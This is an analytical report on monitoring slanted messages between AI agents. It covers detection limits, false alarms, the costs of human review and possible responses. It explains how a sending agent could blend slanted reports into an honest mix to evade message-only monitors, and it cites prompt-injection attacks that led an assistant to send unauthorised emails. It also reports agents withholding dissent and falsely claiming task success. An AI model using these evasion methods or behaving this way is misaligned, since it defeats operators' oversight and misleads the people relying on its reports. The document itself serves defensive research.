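The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. An agent that accepts 80% of valid corrections and 30% of manipulations has a sensitivity of z(0.80) − z(0.30) = 0.842 − (−0.524), or about 1.37. A second agent that accepts 50% of valid corrections and about 9% of manipulations has the same sensitivity. The second agent looks much safer to a monitor that counts only successful manipulations, but it is no better at telling the two apart and just accepts fewer of both.

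The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way in 96% to 100% of conversations regardless of who was right, which was too often to give it a reliable score. Citing a source that the models couldn't check made five of the seven more likely to give way and four worse at telling valid corrections from manipulations. Forceful wording made little further difference.

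Telling a model to revise its answers only on checkable grounds mostly made it less likely to revise them, whether the challenge was right or wrong. When users claimed authority, this instruction cut Llama's acceptance of wrong challenges from 97% to 11%, but it also cut its acceptance of valid corrections from 99% to 38%.

Hao and colleagues found the same trade-off among agents. They could predict fairly well which copies would adopt another's answer (an AUROC of 0.80), but were much worse at predicting which would abandon a correct answer for a wrong one (0.66). When they discouraged the 20% of copies most likely to switch from doing so, good and bad switches both fell, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

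Basta and colleagues studied open pressure from users, so their scores don't measure resistance to framing. A researcher could adapt the method by writing equally favourable reports about good and bad suppliers and counting how often the agent signs in each case. The score would describe the agent's behaviour over many reports, but it wouldn't show whether a particular report was misleading.

Their second experiment is a reason to measure choices as well as stances. The models acted as customer-service agents that were allowed to change an account only for verified users. Five of the seven never broke this rule under pressure, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers. A shift in what an agent says may therefore have no effect on what it does when a clear rule governs the action, though an instruction like "choose a good supplier" is much looser.

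For a single message, paired reading best answers the objection about good evidence, because both versions contain the same facts. But it can't show which version led to the better choice. A report that opens with two failed tests in the payment code may rightly move its reader more than a balanced version does.

If the analyst's file is available, the monitor can also have some copies of the purchasing agent read it. If they sign in 50% of runs after reading the whole file, compared with 80% after the analyst's message and 55% after the neutral rewrite, the message probably misled them. If they sign in 80% of runs after reading the file, the slanted message brought them closer than the neutral rewrite did to the decision they would have made with all the evidence.

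## Would detection survive a sender who tries to avoid it?

A monitor that reads only messages can't reliably detect a sender whose slanted messages look like honest ones. If the sender's mix of messages matches the honest mix, it can't shift a reader's average choice, but it can still mislead the reader about particular cases. In published tests, detectors mostly still work on plain paraphrases and do much worse when the persuasion becomes subtler, but few of those tests are fair.

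### The limit on any message-only monitor

Suppose a monitor sees the analyst's message and nothing else. Whatever rule it follows, the rule divides all possible messages into those it flags and those it passes. Call the flagged set A. If S(A) and H(A) are the shares of slanted and honest messages that fall in A, the monitor's recall (or true-positive rate) is S(A) and its false-positive rate is H(A). The gap between them can't exceed the gap for the best set anyone could choose:

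recall − false-positive rate = S(A) − H(A) ≤ largest value of S(B) − H(B) over all sets B

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between slanted and honest messages. It is 0 if both kinds of sender are equally likely to write any given message, and 1 if no message could come from both.

For a small example, sort supplier reports by how they open.

| Opening | Honest senders | Slanted senders | Difference |
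|---|---|---|---|
| The saving | 20% | 60% | +40 points |
| Both sides together | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| The outages | 30% | 10% | −20 points |

The distance is the sum of the positive differences, 0.4. A monitor reaches this limit by flagging every report that opens with the saving, which gives a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%, a gap of 40 points. If it also flags reports that open with both sides, recall rises to 90% and the false-positive rate to 70%, so the gap shrinks to 20 points.

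At low false-positive rates, the limit can be well above the recall a monitor can achieve. If an operator accepts only 1% false alarms, the limit on recall is 41%. In this example, the monitor can then flag at most one in twenty of the reports that open with the saving, so it catches only 3% of the slanted reports.

Real messages differ in far more than their openings, and nobody can calculate the distance for full texts, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible message. A detector's results give a minimum for the distance. The imaginary monitor with a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.125 would show that the distance was at least 0.575, if those rates held on a large sample. A detector's failure is much weaker evidence about the distance, because a better detector might succeed.

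Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) apply the same limit to telling AI-written text from human text in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They argue that the limit becomes less strict when a detector can pool many texts from one source. They were replying to researchers who had used the limit to argue that detection becomes impossible as the two kinds of text converge. In the supplier example, a monitor could flag any analyst that opens with the saving in at least 8 of 20 reports. If the reports are independent, this rule flags 98% of slanted analysts and 3% of honest ones.

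Pooling reports works well against an analyst that slants them consistently. If the analyst slants only one report in twenty, the distance per report falls from 0.4 to 0.02. The number of reports needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance, so the monitor would need about 400 times as many. The purchasing agent would have acted on an important slanted report long before the monitor had collected that many.

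### What blending in costs the sender

The same arithmetic limits the sender. Suppose the purchasing agent also reads only the message, and signs with probability f(m) after message m. Its average chance of signing shifts by

shift = Σ f(m) × [S(m) − H(m)]

Here S(m) is the share of slanted senders' messages that are exactly m, and H(m) is the same share for honest senders. Since f(m) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the agent always signs after messages that slanted senders write more often than honest senders do, and never signs after other messages. This maximum equals the total variation distance between S and H.

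Suppose the agent signs 90% of the time after a report that opens with the saving, 60% after one that opens with both sides, and 30% after one that opens with the outages. It then signs 57% of the time with honest senders and 75% with slanted ones, a shift of 18 points, which is below the limit of 40. A slanted sender that copied the honest mix of openings exactly would reduce both the distance between the two mixes and the shift to zero.

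So if framing changes the agent's average choice, the messages must differ in some detectable way, but this doesn't guarantee a useful monitor. An operator could always build a monitor from a copy of the purchasing agent and flag any report that makes the copy sign. In the example, it would flag 75% of slanted reports and 57% of honest ones. That is the guaranteed 18-point gap, but the monitor would be useless with so many false alarms.

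### An ordinary message about the wrong supplier

The limit on influence concerns averages, and a sender can do harm without changing them. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) gives the example of a used-car dealer. Of the dealer's cars, 30% are good and 70% are bad, and buyers will buy a car only if it has at least an even chance of being good. The dealer promises to pass every good car and enough bad ones that half of the passed cars are good. Under this policy, 60% of cars pass and 40% fail.

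The buyer can't inspect the cars but can count the passes. The dealer could fail all the good cars and pass the same number of extra bad ones. The count would still be 60 to 40 and the buyer would buy as many cars as before, but all of them would be bad. The dealer would keep the good cars, which are worth more to it unsold. The distance between the two sets of messages is zero, so no monitor that reads only the verdicts can tell the policies apart. The limit on influence also holds exactly, because average sales haven't changed.

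The slanted supplier message could work the same way. An honest analyst might write something like "There were some service interruptions last quarter, and the contract is multi-year" if its file recorded the interruptions without a count, gave no exact contract length and mentioned no departed customers. The sentence misleads only because the actual file lists 3 outages, a 36-month contract and a 25% figure for departed customers. A monitor with access to the file could detect the mismatch.

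Lin and Liu prove that a sender has no reason to make such a swap if it benefits equally from every sale, whatever the quality. By that logic, an analyst that just wants contracts signed gains nothing by praising a bad supplier and criticising a good one in its place. The risk comes from a sender that prefers particular suppliers, especially ones the buyer should avoid. Honest senders may suffer too. In the car example, a buyer who foresees the swap stops buying because a pass is no longer informative.

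The limit on influence also depends on the recipient and the monitor reading the same thing. A purchasing agent sees its instructions, its earlier messages and its search results, and a report can influence it more in one context than in another. A monitor without that context could see an ordinary mix of reports while the agent's average choice shifted. *Thought Virus* reports that a bias can even pass between agents in text whose meaning is unrelated to the bias.

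### Must every fixed rule fail?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can stop every deceptive message without also blocking some legitimate ones. In one of their examples, a sender emails an assistant asking it to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming serves the user if this is true, but the sender may have made it up to manipulate the assistant. The assistant sees the same text either way, so a fixed rule would either allow both the honest request and the attack or block both.

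They add a short proof about two situations that look identical to the agent, where an action is appropriate in one but not the other. Any policy must act with the same probability p in both. It carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 1 and at least one is 50% or more. This is the detection limit when the distance is zero.

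The proof is sound, but it is narrower than the title of their paper, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. It applies only where two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they needn't exist in every deployment. A trusted check that distinguishes the two removes the problem for that pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect some ambiguity to remain because attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts and each check covers only some of them. That forecast is reasonable for an assistant that reads email from strangers. An analyst in a company's own pipeline has much less room to invent contexts, because it works from files that the operator can log.

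To detect framing, the check would have to compare the message with the whole file. If the analyst read only favourable sources, the ambiguity returns.

The proof also doesn't show how often a rule will err. One of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own experiments suggests that a simple rule can prevent many unapproved messages. They gave agents 100 email threads that mixed an authorised internal task with a request to write to an outsider, which the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. But none of the threads involved an outside message that the user would have wanted sent without sign-off, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the rule blocks messages the user wants sent.

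### Do detectors survive rewording?

No published test appears to cover slanted reports between agents, but several cover persuasion, bias and propaganda. In the largest, *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite persuasive news passages, diplomats' posts and online arguments, then asked four models whether each text was persuasive. Plain paraphrase lowered F1 by 0.67% on average, while versions that made the persuasion subtler lowered it by 20.42%. The table gives the F1 scores for news.

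| Detector | Original text | Paraphrased | Subtler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

These detectors are old and mostly small, and the large differences between them suggest the choice of model matters. Modzelewski and colleagues also didn't measure whether the subtler texts still persuaded anyone. If those texts were less persuasive, some of the apparent misses were texts that had become less harmful.

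A classifier in *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026) performed about as well on paraphrased text as on the original. It identifies moral emotions in Korean news comments and the people the comments praise or condemn. Its average F1 was 0.84 on 1,000 original comments and 0.81 to 0.85 on paraphrases by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini that shared almost no wording with the originals. The higher scores came when the paraphrasing model knew the correct labels and had to preserve them, which probably made the attitudes clearer. A detector can evidently learn more than a list of words, at least for attitudes that writers express openly.

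Other classifiers rely on single words. In *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), a study of French headlines, hiding names changed 5.3% to 11.4% of a classifier's labels. Hiding the most telling word changed 31.6% of the labels for rhetorical questions. In a short headline, one word may carry the whole frame, so this reliance isn't necessarily a flaw.

Deliberately searching for a classifier's weak points impairs detection more than ordinary paraphrasing does. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) found in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* that small wording changes could often reverse the verdicts of classifiers for hyperpartisan news and propaganda. Larger models were more accurate but not consistently more robust. The researchers read 80 of the most successful changes and found that most kept the original meaning. However, the search programs could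 see the classifier's score and try unlimited versions, and an agent in a pipeline normally couldn't do either. Operators therefore have good reason to hide a monitor's scores from the agents it watches.

Rewording can also create false alarms. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation to texts that four models then judged for social bias. Realistic levels of this noise changed 0.7% to 12.3% of verdicts, depending on the model and the type of noise. Three of the four models switched from "neutral" to "biased" significantly more often than the reverse. GPT-5.4 changed only about 2% of its verdicts. Agents rarely make typos themselves, but their reports may include quotes from customers that contain them.

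### What a fair test would need

A fair test has to change the harmless messages in the same way as the slanted ones. Shill and Nandi (2026) show why in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, which tests detectors of AI-written text. When they altered only the AI texts, one detector's AUROC seemed to rise from 0.75 to 0.996. When they altered the human texts in the same way, it was 0.58. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, the detector flagged 98% of altered human texts. Resetting the threshold for each condition would hide these false alarms, so Shill and Nandi keep it fixed. Modzelewski and colleagues reworded only the persuasive texts, so we don't know how their detectors would treat harmless text reworded in the same way.

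The facts must also stay the same. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) is a good model for this. Its benchmark breaks each of 60 news articles into 6 to 10 facts and includes nine framed versions of each article, covering three kinds of framing at three strengths. Checks confirm that every version keeps the facts and adds no unsupported ones. The detectors also read the 60 unframed articles and are told that there may be nothing wrong. But 60 harmless texts are too few to measure a low false-positive rate, because a detector that flagged none of them could still have a true rate of nearly 5%.

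A test of a pipeline should also measure influence, by giving the reworded reports to the purchasing agent. Suppose rewording cuts a monitor's recall from 70% to 35%, but also cuts the shift in the agent's choices from 25 points to 5. The monitor misses more messages, but those messages do much less harm. Reporting only recall would make the monitor look far worse than it is.

Finally, the test needs to include senders that keep trying. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let an automated attacker revise its emails after seeing how an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded, for up to 15 rounds in each of three attempts. The attacker got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The revised emails contained invented approvals, so they were lies rather than framing. When the researchers told the attacker to use only arguments,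 it rarely succeeded against Claude. It succeeded in 79% of cases against GPT-5.2, though in some of those it broke the instructions and claimed an approval.

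## What do false alarms cost in a pipeline?

False alarms do the most harm when slanted messages are rare and the response to a flag is drastic. A monitor that blocks everything it flags would probably do more harm than good in most pipelines, but one that adds missing facts to flagged messages can be worth running even if most of its flags are wrong. Researchers have measured some of the harm from false alarms in other agent monitors, but apparently not in monitors that look for framing.

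### Most flags may be wrong

The hypothetical monitor in the 100-message table had a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.125. More than half of its flags were correct, but only because a fifth of the messages were slanted. Suppose it reads 10,000 messages, of which 1% are slanted. It catches 70 of the 100 slanted messages and wrongly flags about 1,238 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 5% of its flags are correct.

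If the false-positive rate falls to 1%, the monitor wrongly flags 99 messages, and 41% of its flags are correct. This assumes recall stays at 70%, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold usually misses more slanted messages. The table shows the share of flags that are correct at other base rates.

| Share of messages that are slanted | False-positive rate of 12.5% | False-positive rate of 1% |
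|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 7% |
| 1% | 5% | 41% |
| 5% | 23% | 79% |
| 20% | 58% | 95% |

Test sets usually resemble the bottom row more than the top row. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so a monitor's F1 score on a benchmark is a poor predictor of its performance in use.

False alarms also add up within a task. In a task with 20 harmless messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93% (1 − 0.875²⁰) at the higher false-positive rate and 18% at the lower one. These figures assume that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A monitor that misclassifies one analyst's usual wording as slanted will flag many of that analyst's reports, so the false alarms will be concentrated in fewer tasks.

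Even a correct flag can point to the wrong thing. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that sometimes went rogue partway through a task. A guardrail with 847 patterns had a recall of 86%, but over three-quarters of its alerts came from harmless code the agent had written before it did anything wrong. A framing monitor could likewise flag the slanted supplier message because of the phrase "12% cheaper". A reviewer who checked the price and found it correct would dismiss the alert.

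### How common is slant?

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents in working pipelines send slanted messages. The closest figure covers other kinds of misbehaviour. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate alerts, and none triggered the most severe level. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI deliberately testing the system, and the monitor may have missed some cases.

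Deliberate steering might be just as rare, but ordinary slant is more common. In the tests by Alessa and colleagues, about one in five ordinary summaries differed in tone from their sources. Agents also share evidence selectively when they are supposed to be cooperating. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models tended to share evidence for their own answer with their team and keep contrary evidence private.

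Counting all of this slant as a target would make the monitor look better without making it more useful. About 58% of its flags would be right at a base rate of 20%, but it would flag nearly a quarter of all messages, often for slant that affects no decision. Targeting only slant that could change the recipient's choice makes more sense.

The operator can then estimate the base rate by having people check a random sample of messages against the evidence. At a base rate of 1%, a sample of 500 would contain only about five slanted messages, so the estimate would be rough.

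### Honest messages that look slanted

Monitors can raise many false alarms even on unframed text. The three models in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* reported framing in 17%, 25% and 75% of the unframed articles. Warnings, recommendations, corrections and assigned arguments would probably trigger even more false alarms, because each is one-sided for a good reason.

A useful warning starts with the danger, and a recommendation naturally focuses on the reasons for its conclusion. An operator might assign one agent to argue for a supplier and another to argue against it, so both messages should be one-sided. A monitor can allow for this only if it has access to the agents' instructions.

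Corrections are the most awkward case. Suppose a second analyst reads the slanted supplier message and replies that the supplier had 3 outages, has a 36-month lock-in and has lost 25% of its reference customers. This reply contains all three adverse facts and no favourable ones, so it gets the lowest possible score, −1, on the *JANUS* measures of both selection and emphasis. The slanted message scored only 0.33 and 0.25. A monitor that scored each message separately would therefore flag the correction more readily than the message it corrects. If it scored the two together, the selection score would be 0, because between them they include every fact.

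*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) describes a test set of harmless prompts containing words like "ignore" and "system", which some injection detectors mistake for signs of an attack. A framing monitor that had learned to associate alarming words with slant would be prone to the same mistake with genuine warnings.

### Blocking and delay

Guardrails for agents often stop harmless work. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several guards on teams of agents answering ordinary exam questions. Language models acting as judges blocked 17% to 54% of the harmless traffic and cut accuracy by up to 24.4 percentage points. On one set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 24.5%.

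In *AgentGuard* (2026), a guardrail for coding agents reduced the share of harmless tasks they completed from 49% to 42%. It also raised the share of adversarial steps they handled correctly from 25% to 63%, so some operators might accept the loss.

False alarms depend as much on a monitor's settings as on its method. The system in *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 legitimate actions by default and 18 of them at its strictest setting. Fourteen of those 18 came from an injection classifier that flagged ordinary actions, such as writing files and sending emails, as attacks.

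Error rates can be much lower than this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may carry out an action. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, a quick first check had a false-positive rate of 8.5%. A second check, which reasons about the actions the first one flags, cut the rate to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, though that test covered only 52 actions.

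Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4% per check, a session with 200 independent checks would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic tells the agent why the classifier blocked the action and lets it try something else, so after a false alarm the agent usually has to retry only once.

Retries are riskier when a monitor checks for framing, because they give a sender trying to slant its reports more chances to find wording that passes. Anthropic's classifier ignores the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A framing monitor has to read that prose in order to judge it.

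Checks also take time. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a second check by a reasoning model took a median of 3.6 seconds. At that speed, holding each of 20 messages in a chain for a second check would add 72 seconds to the task, while holding only the 12.5% that a first check had flagged would add about 9 seconds. In that study, the second check and a rule that let read-only actions through together reduced the share of harmless tasks blocked from 32.9% to 19.7%.

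Interrupting a task midway can be especially harmful. When Yu and colleagues guarded only the final answer, agents completed 72.5% of tasks. Guarding tool calls as well reduced this to 66.4% without making the agents noticeably safer. In the supplier case, this would favour checking carefully once, just before the purchasing agent decides, over intervening at every message.

### Human review

People could check each flag before anything happens, but this takes a lot of time. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators who reviewed possible errors in agents' work took about 20 minutes per run on customer-service tasks and 30 minutes on data-analysis code. A supplier message is much shorter than a full run, but the reviewer would also have to read the analyst's file. At 20 minutes each, the 1,308 flags from the first example would take 436 hours to review, or more than 6 hours for each slanted message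 caught. The 169 flags at the lower false-positive rate would take 56 hours.

Review capacity limits how many messages the monitor can flag. If reviewers can check only 200 of 10,000 messages and the monitor catches 70 slanted ones, its false-positive rate can't exceed 1.3%.

Reviewers who see too many alerts may start ignoring them. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes data reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day, abandoned them, and went back to inspecting data by intuition. When the alerts seemed uninteresting, the reviewers couldn't tell whether it was a quiet day or the threshold was wrong.

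Evidence also suggests that approval becomes a habit. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions without knowing that one prompt would contain a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers rejected it when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the tool that did better.

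In real use, people approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Reviewers may therefore do better if the monitor sends them whole decisions to review, such as whether to sign the contract, instead of every doubtful phrase.

### Lost dissent and the monitor's own lean

Blocking a one-sided message can also remove the only objection. Mansuri and colleagues tested the loss of objections in teams whose agents each held different clues, so a team could find the right answer only by pooling them. They asked each agent privately for its answer and compared it with what the agent told the team. The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority still states the majority's answer.

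In their mathematical model, a small minority with the right answer can win over the team only if the withholding rate is below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here γ measures how strongly visible dissent corrects the team, and a is how often an agent that goes along with the majority also adopts the majority's answer in private. If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the limit is about 0.55. In the experiments, teams gained less from discussion as agents withheld dissent more often, and the gain nearly disappeared when agents were made to always withhold it.

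A monitor that blocked dissenting messages could do similar damage, though an agent whose message is blocked hasn't had to repeat the majority's answer and may be less likely to adopt it.

Some monitors look for unusual messages, so they are likely to flag dissent. *BlindGuard* (2025) flags agents whose messages differ from the rest of the group's. In its failure analysis, some honest agents looked suspicious because they calculated an answer directly, while some malicious agents escaped detection by staying on topic and adding plausible caveats. In a supplier discussion, the only agent to mention the customers who left could look like an outlier.

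A monitor can also be biased. Wang and colleagues found that the language model in their news tracker associated climate change with Democrats and crime with Republicans, regardless of what an article argued. A supplier monitor might similarly treat any mention of outages as hostile, and would then flag warnings more often than praise. Because it reads every analyst's messages, it could influence purchases more than any single analyst does.

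An operator could test for this by writing pairs of equally one-sided reports, one favoring a supplier and one against it, and comparing how often the monitor flags each kind.

### When is a flag worth acting on?

The answer depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a flagged message contains harmful framing. Responding to it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Responding is the better choice when

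p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

When a monitor misses a harmful message, the cost to the operator is the harm that a response would have prevented, minus the cost of responding.

Suppose a harmfully slanted supplier report causes an average loss of $2,000. Attaching the missing facts costs $1 and prevents half of that loss, so a false alarm costs $1 and a miss costs $999. The threshold for attaching them is 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.1%. Blocking the report prevents the whole loss but delays the purchase, which costs $500. A false alarm then costs $500 and a miss costs $1,500, so the threshold for blocking is 25%.

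When 5% of flags are correct, attaching the facts is easily worthwhile, but blocking isn't. When 41% are correct, either is better than doing nothing.

Human review falls in between. If a review costs $20 and always catches the problem, the threshold is 1%. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of problems, as Anthropic's testers did, reviewing a real problem prevents an average loss of $272, and the threshold rises to 7.4%. Reviewing every flag from the first monitor would then cost more than it saved.

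These dollar amounts are invented, and an operator would have to estimate its own. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for monitors that read a model's internal activations, but doesn't measure what false reviews and blocks cost. The probability is also hard to estimate. Akinrele and Gowda point out that classifiers are often overconfident, so a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance that the message is slanted. Checking a sample of past flags with similar scores would give a better estimate.

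Research on robots shows how much the response to an alarm matters. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that interrupt a robot when it seems about to fail. With the strongest controllers, which rarely need interrupting, the study couldn't show that any monitor was better than never intervening. Having the robot attempt a scripted recovery, instead of stopping and resetting it, reduced the excess cost of the alarms by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. The monitors did better with weaker controllers and helped most in a setting where the robot failed 34% of the time.

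### Choosing a response

An operator can respond to a flag in at least seven ways.

| Response | Cost if the message was harmless | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Almost nothing | Doesn't affect the current decision |
| Annotate it | The warning may bias the reader | Doesn't supply missing facts |
| Attach omitted facts | A few more lines to read | Needs the sender's evidence |
| Ask for a neutral rewrite | Another model call and perhaps a weaker warning | May leave most of the slant |
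| Fetch the source | Much more to read | Doesn't help if the source is slanted |
| Add an opposing sender | Another agent's work | Can make a one-sided case look balanced |
| Block it | Lost information and a stalled task | Can remove dissent |

Anthropic's coding tool uses annotation when one agent hands its results back to another. If the classifier flags the first agent's work, the tool adds a security warning to the results but still delivers them. The receiving agent gets all the information, but a warning can itself slant how an agent reads a message.

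In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), language models judged two summaries from the same model with different labels. The labels alone shifted 29% to 51% of the judges' probability towards the favoured summary. An annotation such as "the file lists 3 outages and a 36-month lock-in" is therefore safer than "this message is slanted", because it remains useful even if the flag was wrong.

Other results also favour supplying facts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure worked much better than telling models to look past the wording, though they caution that more consistent advice isn't necessarily better. In Lee and colleagues' study, adding back dropped context also undid some of the changes in investment calls. But a monitor that chooses which facts to attach could introduce its own slant, so it should follow a written list of what a supplier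 report must contain.

Neutral rewrites seem less reliable. When the models in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* tried to remove the framing from news articles, they kept most of the facts but undid only 4% to 7% of the framing edits. They did worst on changes to order, undoing 1% to 4% of them. Even when a model had correctly identified the type and direction of the framing, its rewrites undid only 7% of the edits. The rewrites might still have made the articles more balanced in ways this measure would not capture.

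An opposing sender can help when there is a real case on both sides. In the simulated discussions, two opposing persuaders left the average stance close to where the model would have started without them. But if a supplier is clearly unsuitable, an agent that has to defend it may make a bad choice look reasonable.

### Cheap detectors as a first pass

A detector that takes little compute can be used to select which messages get one of the more resource-intensive responses. The best evidence for this concerns another failure, in which an agent says it has completed a task when it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied this "false success" in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The table compares a simple classifier, which counted words and word pairs, with the best of the language models acting as judges when each flags a fixed share of conversations.

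| Share flagged | Classifier's recall | Classifier's precision | Judge's recall | Judge's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

The classifier took about a thousandth of a second per conversation, compared with about four seconds for a judge. When it flags 10% of conversations, half of its flags are wrong, so Advani recommends it for triage, not as a monitor that acts alone. About 7% of the conversations it sorted were false successes. If that share were 1% and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, only about 12% of its flags would be right.

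False success is easier to study than slant because a database can show whether a refund went through. No similar record shows whether a supplier report is slanted, so a company would have to train its classifier on human judgements, which are inconsistent. The classifier also relied on vocabulary specific to each kind of task. Its AUROC was about 0.83 on new tasks in familiar fields, but a similar classifier scored only 0.69 when it moved between airline and retail conversations. Training on 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new field raised that score to 0.79–0.83.

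The judges' failure may be more relevant to framing, because they tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished the job. A language model that monitors supplier reports could be swayed by their wording in the same way, and would then miss the messages most likely to influence the purchasing agent. A word-counting classifier might avoid that error, but when Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdicts of both the classifiers and the judges changed in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.
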